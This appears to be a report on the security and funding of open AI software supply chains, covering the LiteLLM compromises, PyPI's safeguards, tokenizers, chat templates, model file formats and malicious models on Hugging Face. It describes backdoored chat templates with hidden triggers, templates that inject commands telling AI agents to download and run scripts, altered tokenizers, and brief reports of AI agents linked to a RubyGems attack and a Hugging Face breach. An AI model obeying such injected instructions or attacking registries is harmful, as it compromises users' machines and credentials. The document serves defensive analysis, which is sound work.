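The company also opened a private registry on 12 November. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that once a security fix is public, attackers can use AI agents to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have had time to install the fix. BerriAI will therefore distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately before it publishes them. PHP's developers had faced the same problem a week earlier, when news of two flaws leaked before the patches were ready. But a private fix can also leak, and anyone without access to the registry will wait longer for protection. The registry also has little to do with the October attack, which did not exploit a flaw in LiteLLM's code.

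PyPI advises developers to set their tools to ignore releases less than about three days old. This delay would have kept out all three malicious versions, because PyPI blocked each of them within hours. It works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime, and it can hold up urgent fixes unless developers make an exception for them. FutureSearch, which was affected by the March compromise, began staying a release or two behind. It later ran into a billing problem that LiteLLM's developers had fixed three weeks before FutureSearch deployed its older version.

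### PyTorch in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024

Attackers had published malicious code through two well-known AI libraries before. In December 2022, someone uploaded a fake package to PyPI under the same name as a dependency that PyTorch hosted on its own server. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds, its daily test versions, could get the fake package instead of the real one. It collected files and login keys from their machines. The fake package had only a few thousand downloads, and it did not affect the stable version of PyTorch that most people use.

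PyTorch did not lack money. Meta had built it, and several of the largest technology companies were backing its new foundation. Its developers had not reserved the dependency's name on PyPI, although doing so was free. They reserved it afterwards and also renamed the dependency.

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, is more like what happened to LiteLLM. Ultralytics had fixed a weakness in its build automation that August, then accidentally reintroduced it. Attackers exploited it to publish two malicious releases. Ultralytics removed them, but two more appeared a few days later. PyPI traced the second pair to a publishing token that Ultralytics no longer needed but had not revoked. Like BerriAI in October, Ultralytics knew it had a security problem but left a working credential in place when it cleaned up.

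### Would more money have helped?

The direct repairs took little money or work in all these cases. Revoking a key takes minutes, PyPI doesn't charge for trusted publishing, and pinning a scanner to a known version is a small change to a configuration file. Separating the stages of BerriAI's build took more engineering, but the company did it within a week of the March attack. Trivy's owner is a security company with far more money than BerriAI, having raised more than $300 million from investors, but it still failed to replace its credentials cleanly.

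BerriAI also had more security staff and outside help in October than in March, including a director of security and an outside audit. On 8 September LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how a company's security controls worked over a period of time. By then the exposed master key had been valid for more than three months. The auditors may not have looked at an experimental tool, but attackers can exploit tools that an audit doesn't cover.

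BerriAI showed some signs of thin staffing. Dholakia and Jaff ended their March update by advertising for one engineer to secure the build system and another to secure the application. This suggests that the company had too few people for both jobs, although it could have been adding to an existing team. The clearest effect came on the morning of 21 October, when malicious container images stayed up for almost an hour after PyPI had blocked the package. Someone on call with the right access could have shortened that delay but wouldn't have kept the attacker out.

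Haste probably contributed more. According to LiteLLM's *Release cycle*, a new stable version comes out every week. The company published 41 blog posts in September 2026, 12 of them announcing support for new models on the day of their release. These posts are partly marketing, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But one of the company's incident reports describes a fault that made LiteLLM use more and more memory. Developers merged a fix on 3 September, but the version the company declared stable two days later did not include it. A customer's servers then crashed repeatedly.

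In October the company relaxed its approval rule to publish faster. If Jensen and Wang are right, this made the attack harder to notice but was not essential to it. The Agent Platform may be a better example of how haste weakened security. BerriAI connected an experimental tool to its main code with an owner's personal token, which was presumably quicker to set up than a separate account with few permissions.

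Excessive permissions are the most convincing explanation of how a small failure became a malicious release. In March, the Trivy scanner could read the publishing credentials, although it only needed to read code. In October, a tool for proposing changes could change anything. With narrower permissions, the malicious version of Trivy would have had no publishing token to steal, and an attacker with the leaked master key could only have proposed changes, which an engineer could have rejected. These limits would have worked even if BerriAI had still failed to pin Trivy or revoke the key.

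This does not entirely rule out a shortage of people, because somebody has to set the limits and recheck them when the system changes. The October case is close to a documented example of underfunding, because BerriAI's staff knew about the exposed key and knew what to do. But Jensen and Wang do not say why nobody revoked it. An overworked engineer may have put it off, or two people may each have thought the other had done it. More staff would help in the first case but might make the second more likely.

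A general grant to BerriAI could easily have gone into more features and releases. It would have been cheaper to pay an outsider to check twice a year which credentials still worked, who held them and what each allowed. If the outsider had checked experimental tools, they could have found both the master key and the owner's token during the summer.

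## The Python Package Index: a registry run by a nonprofit

The malicious versions of LiteLLM reached developers through the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can open an account and publish a project, and anyone can download it for free. Each version of a project is called a release and can hold several files, such as one for Windows and another for Linux. There are now about 9.9 million releases, according to PyPI. The registry's staff do not review packages before they become available and usually step in only after somebody reports a problem.

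### How much passes through PyPI

PyPI served 526 billion downloads in 2024, 84% more than the year before, according to the Python Software Foundation's *2024 PSF Annual Impact Report*. In 2025 it sent 1.92 exabytes of data, or nearly 2 billion gigabytes (PyPI, 2025). By August 2026 it was sending about 10 petabytes a day (PyPI, 2026). A full year at that rate would be 3.65 exabytes, almost double the 2025 total.

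These figures do not separate AI from other uses of Python, but open AI development clearly depends on the registry. It's FOSS's *After Rejecting US Government's Aid Over DEI* notes that most machine learning frameworks rely on Python. Developers normally get PyTorch, Transformers, vLLM and LiteLLM from PyPI. PyTorch also distributes files from its own server, llama.cpp is mostly written in C++, and model weights come from hubs, but it would be unusual for a team to train or serve an open model without installing anything from PyPI.

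AI also adds to the load on PyPI, which attributes part of its recent growth to AI agents that install packages for users. The developer rushter found in *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* that many new packages relate to language models. Some projects also publish very often, and one released 392 versions on a single day in March 2026.

### What it costs and who pays

The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, took in $4.3 million in 2024 and spent $5.8 million, not counting donated services. About half of its programme spending went to PyCon US, its annual conference. Another $1.3 million went to a category that includes infrastructure and packaging. Even if all of it had gone to PyPI, the registry would have cost the foundation only about $2.50 per million downloads.

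It costs so little because technology companies donate most of the hosting. Fastly, which keeps copies of files on servers around the world, answers almost 99% of requests. Amazon Web Services gives credits that cover nearly all the cost of the rest, such as logins, uploads and search. If a donor like Amazon withdrew, the foundation would have to move the service quickly or pay tens of thousands of dollars a month. Fastly signed a five-year agreement in 2024, but Amazon renews its support one year at a time. The foundation's use of Amazon's credits had grown by only 25% in eight years, while traffic rose enormously, but its Amazon costs rose by 69% between July 2025 and July 2026.

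Donated hosting still needs staff to maintain it. For about two weeks in August 2026, some users got errors when downloading files. A faulty setting in Fastly's network caused part of the problem, and PyPI's staff found several older mistakes in their own configuration while investigating.

The foundation's money comes mainly from the conference, sponsors and individual donors. Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic pay at the highest sponsorship level, according to the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Welcomes Hudson River Trading (HRT) as a Visionary Sponsor* (2026), so some of the companies that profit most from AI do contribute. Government support has been small. The Python Software Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency and PSF Security Partnership* (2025) announces €86,000 from the German agency, partly for a safer way to recover lost PyPI accounts.

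In November 2025, the Python Software Foundation warned that corporate investment had declined overall while Python use kept growing. PyCon US, which used to bring in money, had run at a loss for three years. The foundation had enough money to operate for more than six months, but it prefers to have enough for at least twelve.

Four employees supported PyPI in October 2025: two on infrastructure, one on user support and one on security. The director of infrastructure then left. By August 2026, one person was working full time on infrastructure for all the foundation's services. PyPI, which hosts more than 800,000 projects, had one and a half full-time employees for new features, security reports and maintenance, plus one for support requests. The foundation's director of engineering called the gap between demand and staffing a risk to Python packaging and wrote that every planned improvement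 was slower than it should be.

An earlier hire shows that one salary can make a large difference at this scale. Until July 2024, people who had lost access to their accounts waited about five months for anyone to look at their request. The foundation then hired its first support specialist, and within six months the wait had fallen to two days. PyPI (2026) reports that she resolved 2,221 such requests in 2025. Delays are a security risk because a locked-out maintainer cannot publish a fix, and careless resets are also a risk because they could give an impostor control of a popular project.

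### A refused grant and a gift of the same size

In January 2025 the foundation applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $1.5 million over two years to improve the security of Python and PyPI. It wanted to build tools that would check every package at upload instead of waiting for reports. The tools would use capability analysis, which examines what a package can do, such as read files or send data elsewhere. The foundation planned to design them using a collection of known malware, and other registries could have used the results.

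The NSF recommended the proposal for funding, but the grant terms required the foundation to affirm that it would not run programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "discriminatory equity ideology". The clause ended by referring to violations of federal anti-discrimination law. The condition covered everything the foundation did, including work the grant would not pay for. In *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*, posted in October 2025, the foundation's staff explained that it could not agree because its mission statement commits it to supporting a diverse community.

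The foundation also had a financial reason to refuse. If the NSF found a violation, it could have demanded back money that the foundation had already spent. At the end of 2024, the foundation had about $1.55 million in net assets that donors had not reserved for particular purposes, and repaying the full grant would have taken nearly all of it. The foundation had asked for clarification of the ban and still wasn't satisfied. The reference to federal law could be read as limiting the ban to programmes that were already illegal, but the foundation would have carried the risk if the government read it more broadly. Its board voted unanimously to withdraw. Supporters gave more than $150,000 in the following week or so, about a tenth of the grant.

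Anthropic filled the gap less than three months later, in January 2026, when the foundation announced that the company would give it $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security (*Anthropic has made a large contribution to the Python Software Foundation*). The money will fund largely the same projects as the NSF proposal, including automatic review of every upload and a dataset of known malware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. Some of it also supports the foundation's ordinary work, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). At $750,000 a year, the gift equals about 17% of the foundation's 2024 income.

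The NSF proposal is good evidence that a lack of money held back a particular safeguard, because the foundation had identified a weakness and designed a remedy but could not pay for it. Whether the refusal led to any attack is less clear. PyPI still relied on reports to find the malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026, but a two-year project starting in late 2025 might not have produced working tools by then. The tools could also be less reliable on AI packages, because some legitimate ones behave like malware. LiteLLM handles secret keys and sends data to other companies' servers, and rushter notes that many new packages for language models run code that they assemble at runtime, which is also common in malware.

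### How the main protections work

Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required all accounts to use two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. A thief with only a maintainer's password therefore cannot get in. But a fake login page can collect both the password and the code, and the attacker can pass them to the real site within seconds. A physical security key prevents this because it works only with the real site's address. PyPI reported in 2025 that just over half of active users had set up a method that resists such attacks. People who use codes must now also confirm some logins by e-mail.

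A stolen publishing token gets around all of this. Build systems have nobody present to enter a code, so many upload with a stored token that needs no second factor. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March used such a token. An attacker can also buy a web domain that a maintainer has let lapse and receive the maintainer's password-reset e-mails. This happened to the PyPI package ctx in 2022, according to Willison. PyPI now checks for expiring domains and in the summer of 2025 stopped trusting more than 1,800 e-mail addresses.

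Trusted publishing gets rid of the stored token. The maintainer registers with PyPI which code repository and build procedure may publish the project. When that procedure runs, the build service, such as GitHub, issues a signed proof of its identity. PyPI checks the signature, confirms that the identity matches the registered one, and returns a credential that soon expires, so a thief would have little time to use it. But an attacker who controls the build system can request a new credential, as happened to LiteLLM in October. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects had adopted trusted publishing, but it accounted for only about a fifth of that year's uploads.

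PyPI also accepts attestations, which are signed statements of where a file was built. The build system signs a record linking the file's hash to a repository and an exact version of the source code. PyPI publishes the record with the file, and anyone can check that the two match. Attestations would help against a packaged release that differs from its public source code, as happened with XZ Utils. An attestation cannot show that the source code is safe, and it is useless if nobody checks it. Projects that use trusted publishing through GitHub's standard tool produce attestations automatically, but only 17% of uploads in 2025 had one.

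When these measures fail, PyPI can quarantine a project, which blocks installation while the staff investigate. Users report suspected malware through a button on the project's page. PyPI gives more weight to reports from trusted researchers, and enough of them trigger a quarantine automatically. This happened with Telnyx, a package that the same attackers compromised a few days after LiteLLM. Telnyx still stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM, partly because the first report came later. Quarantine limits the number of victims but can't recover passwords that the malware has already stolen.

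The newest of these protections closes a gap that no attacker is known to have exploited. PyPI used to let maintainers add files to a release at any time, usually to support a new version of Python. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. Users who had pinned the version number might have received it, unless their tools also checked the file's hash. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The rule doesn't stop attackers from publishing a new malicious release, as they did in both LiteLLM compromises.

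### What the security money bought

Amazon paid $144,000 in 2023 to create the job of PyPI Safety and Security Engineer, which Mike Fiedler took. The contract was for one year, and the foundation would have to find money for later years (Durbin, 2023, *Announcing the PyPI Safety & Security Engineer role*). Amazon and a Georgetown University research centre supported the job in 2024, and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open source security, has paid for it since.

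Fiedler made two-factor login, which had been optional since 2019, compulsory. He also built the reporting button, the quarantine system and the check for expiring domains. He developed the 14-day rule with Seth Larson, the foundation's security developer, whom Alpha-Omega also pays. Sigstore, the project behind the signing system, reports that Google's open source security team and the security firm Trail of Bits built the attestations. Trail of Bits also did much of the work on trusted publishing, with funding from Google.

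A company paid for a specific job at PyPI, and the person who got it built safeguards that PyPI had lacked, which is unusually direct evidence that funding produced them. Before March 2024, people could report malware only by e-mail. In 2025 PyPI handled more than 2,000 reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. There is no equally precise figure for the earlier period. PyPI says only that volunteers removed malware when they had a spare moment.

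The 14-day rule also shows how paid time can help even when the code is simple and a volunteer could have done the work. Developers first discussed the idea in January 2024, but it stalled for two years because some projects relied on adding files to a release later. After the LiteLLM attack in March 2026, PyPI's staff examined the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had added a file for the latest version of Python more than 14 days after a release. Fiedler took the idea to a meeting of packaging developers, who accepted it, and Larson wrote the code.

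The number of attacks the safeguards prevented is harder to determine. Filippo Valsorda, an open source maintainer, examined 18 supply-chain compromises from 2024 and 2025, including some outside PyPI. In Willison's summary, five began with phishing, about five with stolen long-lived credentials and one with an expired domain. PyPI now has defences against these causes of about 11 of the 18 compromises, provided that maintainers use them. A registry can do much less about the four that came from badly configured build systems, or the three in which a maintainer handed control to someone untrustworthy, as in XZ Utils.

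### Asking heavy users to share the cost

In their September 2025 letter, PyPI's operator and seven other organisations argued that companies that use registries heavily should help pay for them. The options in the Eclipse Foundation's copy of the letter include paying in proportion to use, buying faster or more reliable access, and paying for extras such as usage statistics. The signatories also pointed out that some companies distribute parts of their commercial products through public registries, which saves them the cost of running their own delivery network.

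The operators have since formed a working group at the Linux Foundation. According to ITOps Times, one of its main aims is to develop funding models that registries can adopt. In May 2026 OpenSSF published the operators' second appeal, which called for commercial users to become paying customers. The signatories now included Ruby Central, which runs the RubyGems registry. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that RubyGems suspended new registrations that month because of an attack that researchers later linked to OpenAI's agents.

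At PyPI, the letter has so far led to more plans than income. The registry already offered paid accounts for companies, and had approved nearly 5,000 company accounts by November 2025. They bring in some money every month, but the foundation has not said how much. In August 2026 it was still surveying companies about their interest in service agreements and considering limits on the heaviest users.

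PyPI promises that publishing and installing packages will always be free at reasonable levels of use. This protects students and volunteers, but it gives companies that only download packages little reason to pay. Limits on heavy use could change that, since these companies would have to buy a higher allowance or keep their own copies of the files. Keeping copies would bring PyPI no income but would reduce its load. The developers of setup-uv, a widely used tool for automated builds, have already stopped it from making unnecessary requests to PyPI.

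## Tokenizers, chat templates and model file formats

An open model's files include its weights, a tokenizer, a chat template and a configuration file that describes the model's design. Large companies own much of the software that reads these files, so it has far more funding than OpenSSL or XZ Utils had. But only a few people write most of this software, and a flaw in it can let a downloaded model run an attacker's code.

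### How a tokenizer works

A language model works with numbers, so a tokenizer must first convert text into them. It cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and looks up each piece's number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *SentencePiece Python Wrapper* (Kudo, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of 1,000 pieces. The tokenizer splits "This is a test" into "This", "is", "a", a space, "t" and "est", and replaces them with the numbers 284, 47, 11, 4, 15 and 400. It breaks up "test" because the word is not in the vocabulary. Google's open model Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 pieces, which leaves room for many more whole words.

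Developers build the vocabulary from sample text before they train the model. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single pieces, while rare ones remain split into several.

The model receives only the numbers that the tokenizer assigns to pieces of text. During training it learns how to use the number 400, and what it learned is useless if 400 later stands for something else. With a completely different tokenizer it would produce nonsense, which people would notice, but a small mismatch is harder to spot. If somebody swapped the numbers for "is" and "a", the model would receive "This a is test" while the user saw "This is a test". Because the model depends on these numbers, developers can't replace a tokenizer as easily as a faulty library.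 They have to keep the old one, including its mistakes, or retrain at least part of the model.

### Who maintains the tokenizer libraries

Three tokenizer libraries are widely used: Hugging Face's tokenizers, OpenAI's tiktoken, and SentencePiece, which Kudo wrote at Google. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open source projects, counts the changes to each library.

| Library | Who made most of the changes | Changes in the latest year counted |
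|---|---|---|
| tokenizers | Four people made 78% of 1,875 | 130 by 51 people (to May 2026) |
| SentencePiece | One person made 79% of 751 | 68 by 13 people (to late 2024) |
| tiktoken | One person made about 63% of 51 | 19 by 8 people (to January 2025) |

The tokenizers library looks the healthiest. Automated systems and developers download it about 82 million times a month, and its four main authors all worked for Hugging Face. One of them, Anthony Moi, made half of all changes, but in the latest year the busiest contributor made only about a third. In that year the developers took an average of 13 days to close a reported problem, compared with about a year over the project's whole history. This probably exaggerates the improvement, since recent problems still open don't count towards the average.

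SentencePiece is closer to the XZ Utils pattern. According to Ecosyste.ms, it had 22.5 million downloads a month in late 2024 and only one maintainer account listed on PyPI. The code sits in Google's GitHub organisation, but Google describes it on its *SentencePiece* page as "not an official Google product". It is unclear how much of the upkeep Google pays for. Releases can be far apart, with one in February 2024 and the next in August 2025, according to piwheels' *sentencepiece* page. The project is not abandoned, however, as Kudo published a new version on 5 November 2026.

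OpenAI's tiktoken changes least. Ecosyste.ms counted 51 changes in its first two years, and a later Ecosyste.ms page showed 121 open issues as of June 2026. The library is small and mainly has to support OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI can afford to maintain it.

A tokenizer has to give the same result every time, so a finished library needs few changes, and low activity is not necessarily a bad sign. Each change also gives an attacker another chance to insert malicious code. It is more worrying when only one person can publish releases, because that person may fall ill or lose control of the account.

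### Glitch tokens and altered tokenizers

The best-known tokenizer weakness is the glitch token, a string that has its own number in the vocabulary but that the model has hardly learned to use. Developers often build a vocabulary from older text and then train the model on different text. A string that is common in the first and almost absent from the second can become a glitch token.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to these tokens in early 2023. One example was "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user who had posted many thousands of times in a forum where people count upwards together. The name was in the vocabulary that OpenAI built for GPT-2 and reused for GPT-3. When asked to repeat it, a GPT-3 model answered "distribute". In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, developed a way to find such tokens automatically by looking for ones whose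 weights had barely changed in training. They found that typically 0.1 to 1% of a model's vocabulary was severely under-trained. In a vocabulary the size of Gemma's, that would be about 250 to 2,500 tokens.

Glitch tokens mostly cause strange answers, although they might also help someone get around a model's safeguards. Lack of money doesn't explain them well. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new tokenizer, Chinese speakers quickly found that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from gambling and pornography spam. OpenAI could have afforded to clean the text used to build the tokenizer. A Chinese speaker could have found the problem by reading the list of tokens, which would have taken perhaps an afternoon.

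Deliberately altering a tokenizer is a more direct danger. In 2024 Nvidia's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, described how someone able to edit a tokenizer's file could change the numbers assigned to pieces of text, so that the model received a different request from the one the user typed. Many tokenizers are plain text files that programs load without checking for changes. Comparing the file's hash with that of the publisher's copy would reveal the edit, unless the publisher had made it.

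An attacker can also use a tokenizer file to exploit a bug in the library that reads it. In August 2025, the developers of SentencePiece fixed a memory error that certain tokenizer files could trigger, according to Google's release notes. There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using an altered tokenizer against real users. One reason may be that anyone who can replace the tokenizer can usually replace something more useful to an attacker, such as the chat template.

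### How chat templates work

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text. A small script called the chat template joins the messages and inserts markers to show where the user's turn begins and where the model should answer. Each family of models is trained with its own markers, so publishers ship the template with the model, often in the same file as the tokenizer's settings. llama.cpp uses a format called GGUF, which packs the weights, tokenizer and template into a single file.

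Most templates are written in Jinja, a language originally used to build web pages. Jinja allows conditions, so a template can add a standard instruction when the user has not given one, or a hidden instruction when a message contains a certain phrase. A hidden instruction like this could give the retailer's e-mail model a backdoor even if its weights were exactly the ones a reputable company had trained.

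The security firm Pillar Security demonstrated this attack with GGUF files in 2025. In a larger experiment the following year, Ariel Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 models. The models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present, but did not measurably change without it. The attack needed no training and very little computing. But a template is much easier to inspect than weights, because a programmer can read it in a few minutes. The Hugging Face Hub is the better place to look for real attacks of this kind.

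Templates can also endanger the computer that runs them. In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a popular library for using llama.cpp from Python, ran templates without restrictions, so a malicious one could run any code. Hugging Face's Transformers already ran them in a sandbox, which limits what a script can do. Andrei Betlen, the programmer who did most of the work on llama-cpp-python, fixed the flaw by adopting the same kind of sandbox. Transformers had a paid team, so the difference may reflect a tendency of understaffed projects to miss known precautions. But this is only one comparison, and nobody has documented that Betlen knew of the danger and lacked the time to deal with it.

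### From pickle to safetensors

For years most developers shared weights as pickle files. Opening one can run code, because pickle stores a Python object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call almost any function. Python's own documentation has long warned against opening pickle files you don't trust.

Hugging Face developed safetensors to remove this risk. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a file as a header of at most 100 megabytes, which lists the blocks of numbers in the model, followed by the numbers themselves. A program copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to run. It can also load some of the numbers without reading the whole file. In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside audit by Trail of Bits. The auditors found some loose checks, which the developers tightened,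 but nothing that would let a file run code. Safetensors has since become the default format on the Hub.

This is almost the reverse of what happened with OpenSSL. A company recognised a weakness in a shared component, built a replacement, helped pay for a review and gave the result away. Fewer people would use the Hub if they were afraid to open a stranger's model, which probably made the work worth paying for despite the free riders.

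PyTorch still saves models with pickle, but since January 2025 it has loaded them by default in a restricted mode that accepts little besides weights. A few months later, its developers disclosed that in older versions of PyTorch a malicious file could run code even in this mode.

### How safely frameworks and hubs load models

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) covers five frameworks, which are libraries for building models, and five hubs. Only Hugging Face's hub had documented scanning of uploaded files. The researchers then searched for flaws in Keras, a framework that Google supports, and Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for saving models built with the scikit-learn library. Both had a way to load complete models that was presented as secure, and both described the model in JSON, a plain text format, instead of relying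 on pickle.

The researchers found six new flaws, three in each, all of which let a model file run code when a user loaded it. Replacing pickle with text had not solved the problem, because the text could still specify which functions the library should call.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, and with Hugging Face's permission, researchers uploaded six files that exploited them. The Hub labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never labelled the sixth because one scanner did not finish. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the Hub's scanners supported. The Hub also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained custom code. Labelling the Skops files "not checked" would have been more accurate and taken almost no work.

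Labels like these seem to affect how careful people are. The researchers surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. On a scale of 1 to 10, their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model was 4.5 with its "safe mode" off and 7.8 with it on. The number worried about malicious code was 44 with it off and 8 with it on. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through social media, but the difference is large.

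Lack of funding does not easily explain these flaws. Google's security team at first declined to treat one of the Keras flaws as something to fix, because it no longer considered safe mode a reliable protection. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw. The problem was a lack of agreement about what safe mode was supposed to guarantee.

Safetensors avoids this problem by storing only weights. But the user still needs code to turn the weights into a working model, and usually gets it from the Transformers library. On 4 June 2026 the firm Pluto Security disclosed a serious flaw in Transformers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). A malicious configuration file could make the library run an attacker's code, even if the user had switched off the setting that allows models to supply their own code. Safetensors gave no protection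 because the attack did not go through the weights. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, warned that the flaw could expose passwords and keys for other systems.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw on 3 March without announcing it, according to a news article reposted on longform.social. The public entry for the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), dates from 24 May, so for almost three months users had a fix without knowing they needed it. A company that had pinned an older version had no particular reason to update. A quiet fix gives people time to update only if attackers overlook the public code change.

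*Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), published on 1 September by the US-based CERT Coordination Center, describes a later, milder flaw that let Transformers save a model's code to the user's disk before asking for permission. Saving code doesn't run it, but some affected versions were released after the March fix, so paid developers had fixed one way around the permission setting without closing another.

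### New homes for llama.cpp and safetensors

Both llama.cpp and safetensors came under new arrangements in 2026. When Georgi Gerganov and his team joined Hugging Face in February, the company promised that they would continue to work full time on llama.cpp and keep control of its technical direction. Hugging Face also promised "long-term sustainable resources" in *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), but gave no amount or period. Some commenters on the announcement were doubtful, and one compared llama.cpp to earlier open source projects that had fared badly after a company took them over. Willison (2026) was more optimistic in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, because Hugging Face had looked after Transformers well.

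On 8 April Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, whose parent, the Linux Foundation, now holds the project's trademark, code repository and governance. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work and sit on the technical steering committee, and outsiders now have a written route to becoming maintainers. Neither Hugging Face nor the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) mentions any new money or staff, so the transfer changed the project's control more than its funding. Most of the planned work concerns speed and support for new hardware and number formats, but the developers also hope that PyTorch will adopt safetensors for saving models, which could improve security.

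The difference became more important in September, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. The purchase would make Nvidia the employer of the main developers of both projects. It would not give Nvidia the safetensors trademark or sole control over that project's rules. For llama.cpp, users have the open licence and Hugging Face's promise that the project will remain autonomous.

### Enough money, but from few companies

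These parts are not underfunded in the way OpenSSL was. Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year and has said it is nearly profitable, according to Fortune (2026). Google and OpenAI are far richer. Euronews (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said open source AI "needed more resources", but he was explaining why he had approached Nvidia about a sale, not talking about tokenizers or file formats in particular. Two core maintainers may well be enough for a format as simple as safetensors.

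No public record shows that developers knew about any of the flaws in this software but lacked the money to fix them. The cheapest improvements, such as an accurate label for unscanned files or a prompt notice about the Transformers flaw, mainly required someone to decide they mattered. Underfunding is hardest to rule out for SentencePiece because so much depends on one person, though Google could easily pay for another.

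Companies can also change their plans. In 2023, Google moved the models on its TensorFlow Hub to Kaggle, another of its services. If a company lost interest in one of these libraries, the open licence would let others continue it, much as OpenBSD's developers did with OpenSSL's code. But finding people who understood the library would take time. For SentencePiece, Google or an outside funder could pay a second maintainer now, while Kudo is still there to explain the code.

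## Malicious models on the Hugging Face Hub

Anyone can open an account on the Hugging Face Hub and publish a model in a repository, a page that holds the model's files and a record of every change. As on PyPI, most checks happen after the upload. A malicious model harms the person who runs it, usually by stealing passwords or using the computer to mine cryptocurrency. The Hub also hosts models that could help someone attack other people. These are a separate problem, because they may be safe for the computer they run on. In July 2026, the Hub had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

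Attackers usually publish malicious models from ordinary accounts and don't need to break into the Hub. When an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### A scan of every public model repository

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November that found five malicious ones, or about one in 655,000. All five were in GGUF, the single-file format that llama.cpp uses. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, which makes the rate among them about one in 45,000. This rate is more useful to someone choosing a GGUF model, and part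 of the scan was only meaningful for that format.

The scan looked for two tricks. One is a chat template that adds hidden instructions to the conversation. Models in other formats have templates too, and the scan examined 572,184 of them without running any, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The other trick is a program appended to a GGUF file. The file's header marks where the weights end, and software such as llama.cpp ignores anything after that point, so the model still works normally. Appending a program doesn't work with safetensors, because its loader rejects a file that contains more than the header lists.

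An account called Mir2k had combined the two tricks in two models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. The attached Windows program could steal saved passwords, record the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency. Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. From then on, the models began every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the program. People who had downloaded the models earlier had the program on their computers, but their copies of the models did not give the command to start it.

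The other account, timdedid, published three copies of one small model, with 482 downloads in all. The model's template targeted AI agents. If a user's message contained "What is", the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the user had allowed the agent to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

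The headline of Düzgün's report mentions more than 2,400 victims, but the text acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes this mismatch and adds that the number of infected computers is unknown. It could be close to zero, since every route to infection required a further step by a user or an agent. Faisal reports that the download total had risen to 2,807 by 28 November. Some of the late downloads may have come from people investigating the malware.

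Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. But KIberblick found that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for sharing models, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

### Malicious models that the scan would have missed

The scan covered the Hub on one day and checked only two hiding places. It would not find a malicious pickle file, harmful Python code supplied alongside a model, or a backdoor in the weights. It also could not count models that Hugging Face had already removed, of which there were quite a few that autumn.

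The largest known group of malicious models imitated Qwen2, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the firm Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The attacker started in September 2026 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics chips. The harmful code ran only if the user had allowed the model to supply its own code, which some legitimate models need to do. It installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

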